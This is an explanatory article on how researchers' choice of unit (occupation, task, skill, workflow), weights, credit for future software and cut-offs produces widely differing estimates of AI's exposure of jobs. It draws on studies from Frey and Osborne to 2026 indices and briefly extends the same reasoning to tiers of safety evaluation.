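# How the choice of unit of analysis drives AI risk and capability estimates

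## Occupations, tasks, skills and workflows as units of measurement

Researchers who estimate what artificial intelligence can do at work, or how much danger it adds, usually score small units and add up the scores. The unit of analysis may be an occupation, one activity within an occupation, a skill, an exam question or a finished project. Most readers see only the final figure, and two figures for the same technology can differ widely because the researchers scored different units or added them up differently.

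Three estimates of AI's effect on American jobs differ widely. The most cited is from 2023, when Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, estimated that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could affect the work of 80% of the US workforce. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) placed 23.0% of US workers in exposed occupations. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that Claude covered 33% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, although a language model could in theory speed up 94% of them.

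These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 80% is the share of workers whom a language model could help with at least a tenth of their tasks. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Exposure Scores* that the same data give 19% when the threshold is half of the tasks. The 23.0% is the share of workers in occupations that score above 0.5 on an index weighted by working time. The 33% is a share of tasks rather than workers, and a task is included only if people already use Claude for it.

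### The units, in one job

O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, an official US profile, describes an *occupation* that had about 366,200 employees in 2023. A researcher who scores the occupation gives all of them the same score.

A *work task* is one activity in an occupation's official description. The paralegal profile lists twelve, including preparing affidavits, meeting with clients and filing pleadings with the court clerk. A *skill* is something a person has learned and uses across many tasks, such as writing or active listening. An *ability* is a more lasting attribute, and those listed for paralegals include written comprehension and near vision.

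The profile does not include the remaining units. A *step* is the smallest part of a sequence in which later parts depend on earlier ones. To file a pleading, for example, someone must find the court's rules, format the document to meet them, attach the exhibits and submit it before the deadline, and a mistake about the rules spoils the later steps. The *deliverable* is the finished product, in this case the pleading. The *workflow* is the whole sequence needed for a usable result, from the client's first account of the facts, through research, drafting and the lawyer's corrections, to a pleading that the clerk accepts.

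Work tasks vary a good deal in size. The profile lists "File pleadings with court clerk" as one entry and preparing for trial as another, though preparing for trial may take weeks and contain hundreds of steps. The list also doesn't show the order of the tasks or which ones depend on others. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis would largely fail if a list of tasks turned out to be a poor description of how people do a job.

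### What O*NET contains

Most labor studies take their units from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Version 30.2, released in February 2026, covers 923 occupations in detail and holds 18,796 occupation–task pairs, about twenty per occupation. Version 31.0, from August 2026, has 18,838. Each entry belongs to exactly one occupation, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*, so a task worded the same way in two occupations has two entries. The data also includes a cut-off, since O*NET calls a task "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise.

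O*NET's analysts link work tasks to a hierarchy of activities that many occupations share. The hierarchy has more than 2,000 detailed work activities, which the analysts group into 325 intermediate activities and then into 41 generalized ones, such as "getting information".

Skills and abilities are separate lists. Version 31.0 rates 910 occupations on 10 essential skills, 25 transferable skills and 52 abilities. Every occupation is rated on the same elements, whereas each has its own tasks. The database has files that link skills and abilities to general work activities, but none that link them directly to tasks. A high rating for writing is therefore not enough to determine which of the paralegal's twelve tasks need writing skill, or how much they need.

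Estimates based on skills take fewer judgments to update than estimates based on work tasks. If a new model writes better than the last one, a researcher who scores skills raises one number, which increases the scores of all 910 occupations in proportion to their ratings for writing. A researcher who scores tasks has to decide whether better writing speeds up each of thousands of tasks. Neither method scores occupations that O*NET leaves out. Lund and colleagues point out that the database has no separate category for data workers, whose labor goes into building AI systems.

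### Five choices behind a headline number

Anyone who produces a headline number must choose five things: the unit, the question to ask about each unit, who or what scores it, the aggregation rule (the formula that combines scores for small units into a score for a larger one), and the cut-off above which a unit counts as exposed, automatable or passed. The three opening figures break down into these choices as follows.

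| | 80% of US workers (Eloundou and colleagues) | 23.0% of US workers (Mouchel and colleagues) | 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Work task | Work task | Work task |
| Question | Could a language model halve the time at equal quality? | The same, for a 2026 system that can browse and use office software | Could a model halve the time, and do people use Claude for it at work? |
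| Scorer | People and GPT-4 | Seven AI models, their scores weighted to fit Claude usage | The 2023 ratings and Claude usage records |
| Aggregation rule | Average over an occupation's tasks | Average weighted by working time | Average weighted by working time, then by employment |
| Cut-off | At least 10% of tasks | Occupation score above 0.5 | Minimum usage for each task; none for the total |

All three teams chose the same unit, so the distance between their results comes from the other four rows.

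A small invented case shows the mechanism. A paralegal spends 40% of the week drafting, which a chatbot alone could make twice as fast. Another 40% goes on searching the firm's own files, which a chatbot could speed up only after somebody connected it to them. The last 20% is time with clients, where it is no help. Mouchel and colleagues, like Eloundou and colleagues before them, give the drafting a score of 1 and the client meetings 0. Work that depends on further software gets a weight in between, δ, which both teams set at 0.5. The paralegal's exposure is the sum of each time share multiplied by its score:

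0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × δ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 + 0.4δ

When δ is 0.5, the result is 0.6, which is above the cut-off, so the paralegal counts as exposed. Setting δ to 0 lowers the result to 0.4, and the paralegal no longer counts as exposed, even though the job and the software are the same.

Mouchel and colleagues ran this calculation for the whole country. Under the 2023 ratings, moving δ from 0 to 1 raised the number of exposed workers from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. Which of the two studies gives the higher count also depends on δ. With δ at 0.5, the newer index yields fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings (30.1 million against 36.2 million), but with δ at 0 it yields more (8.6 million against 5.5 million). More evidence about AI would not determine the right value of δ, because δ is how much credit to give today for software that nobody has built yet.

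The wording of the question also affects the estimate. Mouchel and colleagues had their models split each work task into two to five subtasks and judge it by the one that takes the most time, so that speeding up a minor subtask could not determine the label. They also gave the models news reports, research abstracts and facts about the workplace. With this context and no adjustment to Claude usage, 29.9% of workers were in exposed occupations, compared with 52.8% without the context. Scores for individual jobs changed substantially between the 2023 ratings and the final index. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters, who work live and in person, fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

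The International Labour Organization brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) describes three main sources of exposure scores: the judgment of experts or workers, the overlap between patents and job descriptions, and AI models' ratings of tasks. Experts may be too optimistic about progress, workers may misjudge the technology, and models may overrate their own abilities. Lund and colleagues report an experiment by Yin and colleagues, who gave the 2023 rubric to three newer models and got mean exposures that differed 3.6-fold. Gaps this large don't seem to occur everywhere. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three other models applied a different rubric to 17,951 occupation–task pairs and produced occupation means of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. That rubric screens out physical work first, which may explain some of the closer agreement, because Yin and colleagues found the sharpest disagreements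 in supervisory jobs and in jobs that mix physical with mental work. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement with an outside measurement, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

Averaging exposure across an occupation's tasks assumes that each task contributes separately to output. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) argues that two occupations with the same average may fare quite differently if the exposed tasks in one of them form a chain, or if people still perform a bottleneck step, which limits the result however well the other steps go.

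### Exposure, automation, adoption, job loss and uplift

*Exposure* is the extent to which AI could speed up or perform work. *Automation* is narrower and means that AI does the task instead of the worker. A task that takes half as long with a chatbot is exposed, though a person may still perform every part of it. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a worker.

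*Adoption* is what people do with the technology. In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi warn that records of use can badly understate capability where organizations are slow to change. Slow adoption explains at least part of the gap between 94% and 33%. In one of Anthropic's examples, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it. The records come from one company's product, so they also miss what people do with other systems.

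*Job loss* is even further removed, because it depends on wages, on whether firms find the change profitable, and on demand, which can rise when output gets cheaper. The ILO therefore warns against reading exposure scores as predictions of displacement. As of March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory had found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. However, they found that people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant.

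*Uplift* is how much better people perform with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. A capable model can produce little uplift if a search engine would help just as much. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, which exposure scores lack. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews such experiments and reports productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. When the outcome is success or failure, researchers often report a risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

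### An older problem in statistics

Statisticians encountered this problem long before AI. In 1950, the sociologist W. S. Robinson compared birthplace and literacy in the 1930 US census. Across the 48 states, those with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have lower illiteracy rates, with a correlation of about −0.53. Across individuals, the correlation was about +0.12, meaning immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. The results differed because immigrants had settled in states where literacy among the native-born was high. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group data is now called the *ecological fallacy*.

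The same mistake is easy to make in exposure research. Massenkoff and McCrory found that official projections of an occupation's growth to 2034 were 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed coverage. This relationship is between occupations, so it is not evidence that a programmer who uses AI more is more likely to lose their job than one who uses it less.

The geographer Stan Openshaw studied a related problem, which he called the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Statistical results change with the size of the geographic units, and also with where the borders run, even when the units are the same size. In 1979, he and Peter Taylor took the share of Republican voters and the share of elderly residents in each of Iowa's 99 counties, then merged the counties into larger districts in many different ways. Depending on how they drew the districts, they could get almost any correlation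 between −1 and +1.

Coarser units of analysis can make occupations look more alike. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) scores O*NET's 41 generalized activities instead of its thousands of work tasks. With data on ChatGPT use, its estimates for whole occupations range only from 27% to 40%. In the task-based index of Mouchel and colleagues, general pediatricians score 0.05 and market research analysts score 0.89. The two studies use different data, so grouping tasks cannot explain the whole difference, but it tends to narrow the range because every occupation's estimate combines the same 41 scores. The older dispute over whether 47% or 9% of US jobs faced a high risk of automation also arose largely from whether researchers analyzed whole occupations or the tasks that workers reported.

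The analogy with maps is limited because testing a whole workflow adds information, whereas merging counties adds none about the people in them. A workflow test shows whether the output of one step is good enough for the next, which regrouping separate task scores cannot show. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on complete freelance projects, therefore provides information that a list of exposed tasks does not.

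### The same ladder in safety evaluations

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities use a similar hierarchy of units. The smallest is the *test item*, an exam question with a known answer, such as a multiple-choice question about growing a virus. The next is the step, such as a person carrying out one laboratory procedure with a chatbot's advice, or a model finding one flaw in a program. The third is the workflow, which evaluators score by *end-to-end completion*, meaning that every required step has to succeed. The largest is harm caused by an actor, who must want to cause it, obtain the materials, avoid detection and carry out the plan competently.

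The same five choices apply to exams and laboratory trials. For an exam, the unit is the test item, the scorer is an answer key, the aggregation rule is the share of correct answers, and the cut-off may be the average score of human experts. In a laboratory trial, the unit may be one participant's attempt at the workflow, with a physical measurement as the scorer and a risk ratio as the result. A trial can also use two units at once. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices scored both single procedures and the longer sequence. Someone other than the evaluator often sets the last cut-off, a *capability threshold*, which is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

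Nobody can test the top rung experimentally, so analysts infer it from the rungs below and from assumptions about how many people would try and what else would stop them. Averages are less useful here than in labor economics. They help a labor ministry plan for millions of workers, but a biosecurity official has to worry about the rare attempt that succeeds, and a small change in the average participant's score may be weak evidence about such attempts.

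## Scoring whole occupations or the tasks that workers report

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, scored whole occupations and estimated that 47% of US jobs faced a high risk of automation. Three years later Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, economists at the ZEW institute in Mannheim, linked the same scores to what individual workers said they did and estimated 9%. Both figures predate chatbots and are poor guides to what AI can do now. They remain useful because Arntz and colleagues later reran their estimate with only the unit of analysis changed, which separates the effect of the unit from those of the data and the model.

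### From 70 labels to 47% of employment

Frey and Osborne matched the 2010 version of O*NET to official employment figures, which gave them 702 occupations covering about 97% of US jobs. At an Oxford workshop, they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions and task lists of 70 of these occupations. They asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought all of its tasks could be automated, and 0 otherwise. They labeled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

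Frey and Osborne used nine O*NET variables that all occupations share to extend the labels to the other 632 occupations. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts stood for creativity, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence. They expected work that relied heavily on any of these to be hard to automate for a decade or two.

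They then trained a classifier, a program that learned from the 70 labeled cases which combinations of the nine ratings went with a 1. To test it, they trained it on a random half of the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one, was almost 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

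This test measures agreement with the workshop experts, whose judgments nobody could yet check against events. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2019) point out in *Digitalization and the Future of Work* that each score is strictly an estimate of how likely the experts were to call that occupation automatable. A later review, *Behind the headline number*, finds major problems in the method, especially in the subjective labeling of occupations as fully automatable.

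The classifier gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and its results sometimes contradicted the expert labels it was trained on. It classified waiters as automatable, though the experts had labeled them non-automatable. Frey and Osborne set cut-offs at 0.7 and 0.3 and added up the workers in each band, which put 47% of employment at high risk, 19% at medium and 33% at low. Paralegals fell in the high band and lawyers in the low one. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, and they acknowledged that their method did not capture variation within occupations.

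Josten and Lordan (2019), in *Robots at Work*, searched patents for technology that could replace each occupation and classed 47% of jobs in the European Union as automatable, the same share that Frey and Osborne found. However, they considered only 35% of jobs fully automatable. The rest of the 47% were in occupations such as waiting tables, where they expected some establishments to use robots and others to use people. The match with Frey and Osborne is therefore largely a coincidence of definitions.

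### The same scores, applied to individual workers

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different things. They used PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills in which people also report what they do at work.

The American part of the survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each worker matched several of Frey and Osborne's scores. Arntz and colleagues assigned each worker all the matching scores and fitted a regression that predicted the score from the worker's tasks and other characteristics, including gender, education, income and firm size. They gave more weight to the scores closest to the prediction, fitted the regression again, and repeated this until the weights stabilized. They then used the final model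 to score every worker, first in the United States and then in 20 other countries.

At the same 70% cut-off, 9% of American workers were at high risk. The average across the 21 countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. The new scores lay closer to the middle than Frey and Osborne's, which had bunched at the two extremes.

Scoring a whole occupation can miss tasks that most of its workers report. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but in another US survey only 24% of them did their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92% chance, but only 4% of them worked without either.

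### Why the comparison starts at 38%

The drop from 47% to 9% reflects several changes at once. Arntz and colleagues used a different survey, different predictors and a different statistical model. A regression also tends to pull predictions toward the middle, because it averages over whatever its predictors can't explain. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), a follow-up by the same three economists, deals with this problem.

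They kept the survey, the fitted model and the cut-off, and changed only the description of each person's work. When they assigned every worker the median tasks of their occupation, 38% of US workers were at high risk. When they used each worker's own tasks, the share was 9%. The 9-point drop from 47% to 38% therefore comes from data and method, and the 29-point drop from 38% to 9% comes from allowing tasks to differ between workers in the same occupation.

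An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three tasks are hard to automate: negotiating with suppliers, training colleagues and advising clients. A worker who does none of them scores 0.8, and each one a worker does lowers the score by 0.2. Among ten bookkeepers, three negotiate, another three train colleagues, another three advise clients, and one does none of these tasks. Because seven of the ten don't do each task, a profile based on the median for each task includes none of the three. That profile scores 0.8, although nine of the ten bookkeepers score 0.6.

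Ten managers show the opposite pattern. One does all three hard tasks and the other nine do two each, with seven of the ten doing each task. The median manager, taken task by task, therefore does all three and scores 0.2, although nine of the ten real managers score 0.4.

| | Everyone has the occupation's median tasks | Everyone has their own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten bookkeepers | All at 0.8 | Nine at 0.6, one at 0.8 |
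| Ten managers | All at 0.2 | Nine at 0.4, one at 0.2 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share above 0.7 | 50% | 5% |
| Share above 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The average stays the same, but the share at high risk falls from 50% to 5%. With a cut-off of 0.5, changing the unit would have made no difference.

Variation within an occupation has this effect only when workers specialize in different hard tasks, which is how Arntz and colleagues explain their result. If the bookkeepers' scores had varied only slightly around 0.8, most would still have cleared 0.7. The effect also depends on using the median. Giving every bookkeeper the occupation's average score, 0.62, would also put all ten below the cut-off, so some of the 29 points may come from how one summarizes an occupation rather than from scoring whole occupations.

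### A larger group just below the cut-off

Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini used the same survey for a 2018 OECD study, with access to 440 detailed occupations. They started from the 70 hand labels rather than the 702 finished scores. According to Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, they found that 14% of jobs across the OECD countries had a more than 70% chance of automation, and another 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%. They expected significant change in how people do the jobs in this second group. The median job had a 48% chance of automation.

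Lowering the cut-off from 70% to 50% would raise their headline number from 14% to 46% on the same evidence. This is close to Frey and Osborne's 47%, but that figure would also rise with a lower cut-off.

An occupation-level study can also produce a low estimate. Dengler and Matthes (2018) classified 8,000 tasks in a German database of occupations and put 15% of German workers at high risk, close to the 12% that Arntz and colleagues found there. Arntz and colleagues suggest that the database, with some 4,000 occupations, comes close to describing individual jobs. The aggregation rule may matter as much, since Dengler and Matthes calculated the share of each occupation's tasks that machines could do, whereas the Oxford workshop gave each occupation a single yes or no.

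### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey answered that variation within occupations "probably plays a minor role", since the job of a taxi driver or a cashier is much the same everywhere. The 2017 comparison is direct evidence against this, and their reply does not discuss it. Their argument about how firms later adopt technology is better. Farm laborers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. A survey records how firms divide up work today, but a firm that buys new software may well move a bookkeeper's client meetings to someone else and automate the rest of the job.

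They also complained that the 2016 model predicts from workers' characteristics as well as their tasks. It would rate a female taxi driver with a doctorate as safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven for decades. The objection is fair, because a worker's sex has no bearing on what a machine can do. But including those characteristics probably didn't change the US estimate much. Nedelkoska and Quintini left demographic variables out and still found only 10% of US workers at high risk, though they changed other parts of the method too.

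Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, add that the 2016 study derived its task-level estimates from occupation scores, so no expert had judged the tasks themselves. They asked 156 experts to rate individual tasks from 70 occupations on a four-point scale, then extended the ratings to 2,067 work activities. The extension was hard, and their best model came within half a point of the experts' combined rating 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for always predicting the average.

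Finally, Osborne and Frey defended their classifier's confident, extreme scores by pointing out that it had a higher AUC on held-out labels than Nedelkoska and Quintini's linear model. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Moving every score toward the middle while keeping the order would leave the AUC unchanged, even if no score then exceeded 0.7. The labels also covered only the cases that workshop participants were surest about, so success on them is weak evidence of accuracy on the doubtful ones.

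### How much of the gap comes from the model

Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (*The future of employment revisited*, 2023) tested the model and the unit of analysis separately, using Austrian data. They asked 35 experts from research and industry whether technology would take over the characteristic tasks of common occupations to a significant degree within ten years. For a yes/no model, they kept the 45 occupations on which at least three-quarters of the experts agreed, and labeled each 1 or 0. For a fractional model, they used the share of experts who said yes, so an occupation that split the panel evenly scored 0.5.

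| Share of workers above 70% | Each worker's own tasks | Occupation's median tasks |
|---|---|---|
| US, fractional model (Arntz and colleagues) | 9% | 38% |
| Austria, fractional model (Lorenz and colleagues) | 12% | 20% |
| Austria, yes/no model (Lorenz and colleagues) | 45% | Not reported |

In Austria, changing the model moved the result by 33 points, while changing the unit of analysis moved it by 8. A model trained only on clear cases, each forced to 0 or 1, has hardly any examples in between, so it scores most people near 0 or 1. When Lorenz and colleagues required 90% agreement among the experts, the predicted risks rose further, and when they required only 50%, the results moved toward those of the fractional model. Frey and Osborne had similarly labeled only the occupations they were sure of.

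The 2019 claim by Arntz and colleagues that data and method do not explain the gap is therefore too strong. Scoring workers instead of occupations lowered the share at high risk by 29 points in one country and 8 in the other. One likely reason is that Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's scores, which were already polarized, while the Austrian experts' averages included many middling values. Lorenz and colleagues think the lower shares are more plausible, partly because their fractional model predicted held-out cases somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with slightly above 0.6.

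### Variation within occupations in a recent index

*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) extends worker-level scoring to generative AI. Its Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI) draws on a British survey in which workers rate how important each of up to 44 tasks is to their job. A language model estimated how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least a quarter compared with existing tools, using a rubric adapted from Eloundou and colleagues. It made separate estimates for each of 25 occupation groups. A worker's score is the average of these estimates, weighted by importance, so a task rated "essential" counts twice as much as one rated "fairly important".

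In 2023–24, 94% of British jobs had some exposure, but only 13% had at least half of their tasks exposed, and none were fully exposed. The mean score was 0.40. Information technology professionals scored highest and packers and bottlers lowest, roughly the reverse of Frey and Osborne's pattern, in which low-paid work was most at risk. The index also predicted who used AI at work, and older occupation-based measures added no significant predictive power when included in the same model.

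Graduates' jobs scored about 10 percentage points higher than those of people whose education ended with the exams British pupils take at 16. When Henseke and colleagues compared people within the same detailed occupation, the gaps by education, sex, age and ethnicity shrank by at least 85%, and only a small education effect remained. This gives some support to Osborne and Frey's complaint about demographic predictors. Jobs within an occupation can still differ, because two people of the same age and education may do different work. GAISI may understate these differences because it gives all workers in an occupation group the same rating for a given task, so their scores can differ only through the importance they give to each task.

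Average exposure rose by 1.8 points between 2017 and 2023–24, with the ratings of AI held constant. Nearly all of the rise came from employment growing faster in occupations that were already more exposed, rather than from changes within occupations. An earlier study by Alexandra Spitz-Oener, which Arntz and colleagues cite, found the opposite for the spread of computers in Germany. Between 1979 and 1999, nearly all of the decline in routine cognitive work came from people doing different tasks in the same occupation, and less than 1% came from shifts between occupations. Fixed scores for whole occupations would have picked up the recent British change and missed almost all of the German one.

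## Scoring tasks and adding them up to jobs

Participants in Frey and Osborne's workshop judged each occupation with a single yes or no. Since ChatGPT's release, most researchers have instead rated each work task and used a formula to combine the ratings into a score for the occupation. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern, and economists were still using its ratings in 2026.

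### The test of halving the time

Raters put every task into one of four classes, according to how much time a language model could save.

| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| E0 | The model saves little or no time at equal quality, or makes the result worse |
| E1 | A chatbot alone can cut the time by at least half |
| E2 | A chatbot alone cannot, but software built on top of it could |
| E3 | Only a system that also handles images could |

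"Equal quality" means the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues count E3 as part of E2 in all their results. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and set it high because they expected actual time savings to fall short of the raters' estimates. A task that AI shortens by a third therefore scores zero, unless extra software could raise the saving to half.

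People and GPT-4 rated somewhat different units. GPT-4 labeled all 19,265 work tasks then in O*NET and was given the occupation for each. The human raters, many of whom had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, worked largely from the 2,087 detailed activities that occupations share, mostly without knowing which occupations an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" belongs both to casino cashiers, who handle money across a counter, and to online merchants, who need only a computer. A single label for that activity is likely to be wrong for one of them.

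The human raters and GPT-4 agreed for 80.8% of tasks on whether a chatbot alone could halve the time. But both put only about 15% of tasks in class E1, and two raters who each picked that many at random would agree on about 75% of tasks. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was only 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when the question was whether a model could halve the time with or without extra software. So the humans and GPT-4 largely agreed on which tasks were out of reach, but not on which ones needed only a chatbot.

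### Several headlines from one set of labels

Eloundou and colleagues report three versions of their score, which differ only in δ, the credit a task gets when it needs additional software.

| Credit for E2 tasks (δ) | Average task score, human raters | Average task score, GPT-4 | Workers in occupations scoring above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 15% | 14% | 3% |
| Half (0.5) | 31% | 35% | 19% |
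| Full (1) | 47% | 56% | 49% |

The famous 80% figure comes from keeping the half credit and lowering the cut-off from 50% to 10%. A writer could quote the 80% to alarm readers or the 3% to reassure them, and would be reporting the data accurately in either case.

The 80% figure is usually described as the share of workers with "at least 10%" of their tasks exposed, but this wording is imprecise. Tasks that need new software get half credit, so an occupation also scores 10% if a fifth of its tasks need new software and none can be done faster with a chatbot alone. An occupation in which every task needs new software scores exactly 50%.

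The averages in the middle columns use a different unit from the last column. They count entries in O*NET, so a task in a tiny occupation weighs as much as one that millions of retail salespeople perform. If a language model could speed up 15% of tasks, the share of Americans' work it could speed up might be higher or lower.

### The weighted sum, in a ten-task job

Researchers get from tasks to an occupation with a weighted sum. If an occupation has n tasks with scores s and weights w, its score is

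S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

Each s is 1 for an E1 task, δ for an E2 or E3 task and 0 for an E0 task. The formula does not specify the weights. Eloundou and colleagues gave O*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Others have weighted tasks by workers' ratings of their importance, by how often they are done, or by how long they take.

Consider an invented museum educator with ten tasks.

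| Task | Class | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Lead tours for school groups | E0 | 35% |
| Run craft workshops | E0 | 20% |
| Set up and clear the rooms | E0 | 10% |
| Answer emails from teachers | E1 | 10% |
| Write worksheets | E1 | 6% |
| Write text for the website | E1 | 4% |
| Translate leaflets | E1 | 2% |
| Schedule visits in the booking system | E2 | 6% |
| Compile visitor figures | E2 | 4% |
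| Order supplies within the budget | E2 | 3% |

With equal weights, each task counts for a tenth. Four tasks are E1 and three are E2, so if E2 tasks get half credit, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. The E1 tasks take up 22% of the week and the E2 tasks 13%, so weighting by time lowers the score to 0.22 + 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.285.

| | Equal weights | Time weights |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no credit for E2 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
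| Score with half credit | 0.55 | 0.285 |
| Score with full credit | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Exposed at a cut-off of 10%, half credit? | Yes | Yes |
| Exposed at a cut-off of 50%, half credit? | Yes | No |

At the 10% cut-off, the educator counts as exposed under either set of weights. At the 50% cut-off, she counts as exposed under equal weights if δ exceeds one third, but under time weights she does not at any value of δ.

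Equal weights also have the weakness that the score depends on how finely the job is divided into tasks. Suppose O*NET's analysts had listed the school tours as three tasks: welcoming the group, leading it round and answering questions. The job would then have twelve tasks, and the equal-weight score at half credit would drop from 0.55 to 0.46, below the cut-off, although the work itself had not changed. The time-weighted score would stay at 0.285, because the three new tasks would share the same 35% of the week.

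### How much of the week each task takes

O*NET asks workers whether they perform a task and how often, but it does not record how long tasks take. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) converted the workers' answers into yearly counts, from 1 for "yearly or less" through 260 for "daily" to 2,080 for "hourly or more". It then divided each task's expected count by the occupation's total.

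The median occupation in their data has 19 tasks, and on average the top three take up about 31% of the work. If time were spread evenly, any three tasks would take about 16%. Mislabeling one central task can therefore matter more than mislabeling several marginal ones.

These shares measure how often tasks are done, and they equal shares of working time only if all tasks take equally long. If the museum educator leads one three-hour tour a day and answers a two-minute email every hour, the method gives the emails eight times the weight of the tour, though the tour takes more than ten times as long as all the emails combined. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their approach may give too little weight to rare but long tasks.

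Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, try to estimate the missing durations. They ask a language model only which of two tasks takes longer to perform once. A program then searches for durations that match these rankings and add up to a typical working day when each is multiplied by how often workers perform the task. They also collected data from workers in several occupations to check the estimates.

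Under the weights of Eloundou and colleagues, exposed tasks make up 44% of a massage therapist's job. These tasks include writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that they take 16% of the therapist's time. Weighting tasks by time lowers the scores of most occupations but raises those that were already highest, because exposed tasks tend to take up most of the working day in those occupations. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied time weights to a recomputed list of the 25 most exposed occupations, 11 of the 25 changed, with analytical jobs replacing clerical ones.

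Researchers must also choose whether to add up workers or wages. Bouquet and Sheffi find that tasks exposed to software built on language models account for about 42% of employment but 52% of the wage bill, because better-paid people do more of this work. A labor ministry would probably want the employment figure, while an investor estimating the market for such software would probably want the wage figure.

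### Credit for software that nobody has built

The MIT index of November 2026, by Mouchel and colleagues, uses Bouquet and Sheffi's shares as its weights. Its most useful result is a table that gives the number of exposed workers (those in occupations scoring above 0.5) for five values of δ.

| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks (δ) | 2023 ratings | New index, seven models weighted equally | New index, fitted to Claude usage |
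|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Only δ changes within a column, but the raters, rubric and weights differ between columns. For the 2023 ratings, the share of workers counted rises from about 4% to 57%, a more than thirteenfold increase. For the index fitted to Claude usage, it rises about fivefold.

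The older ratings are more sensitive to δ because GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in the software class (E2 or E3), whereas the seven newer models, which also saw news reports and research on each task, put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven placed more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had. The new index thus counts more tasks as within reach of today's chatbots and fewer as within reach of future software, so it gives the higher count when δ is low and the lower count when δ is high.

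The jump from 10.5 to 36.2 million workers between δ = 0.25 and δ = 0.5 comes from the 0.5 cut-off. An occupation with a share *a* of its work in E1 and a share *b* in E2 crosses the cut-off once δ exceeds (0.5 − *a*)/*b*. An office job with 15% in E1 and 80% in E2 crosses at about 0.44. Many large occupations seem to cross at similar values of δ in this range, so a small change in δ moves millions of workers over the cut-off.

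Comparing the fitted index with how people use AI gives little basis for choosing δ, because the correlations are similar across values. Mouchel and colleagues report that the index's correlation with Claude usage across occupations is 0.689 at δ = 0, 0.696 at 0.25, 0.686 at 0.5 and 0.651 at 1. The choice does affect how closely the fitted index and the 2023 ratings agree on the ranking of occupations. Their rank correlation is 0.92 at δ = 0.5 or above, but only 0.54 at δ = 0.

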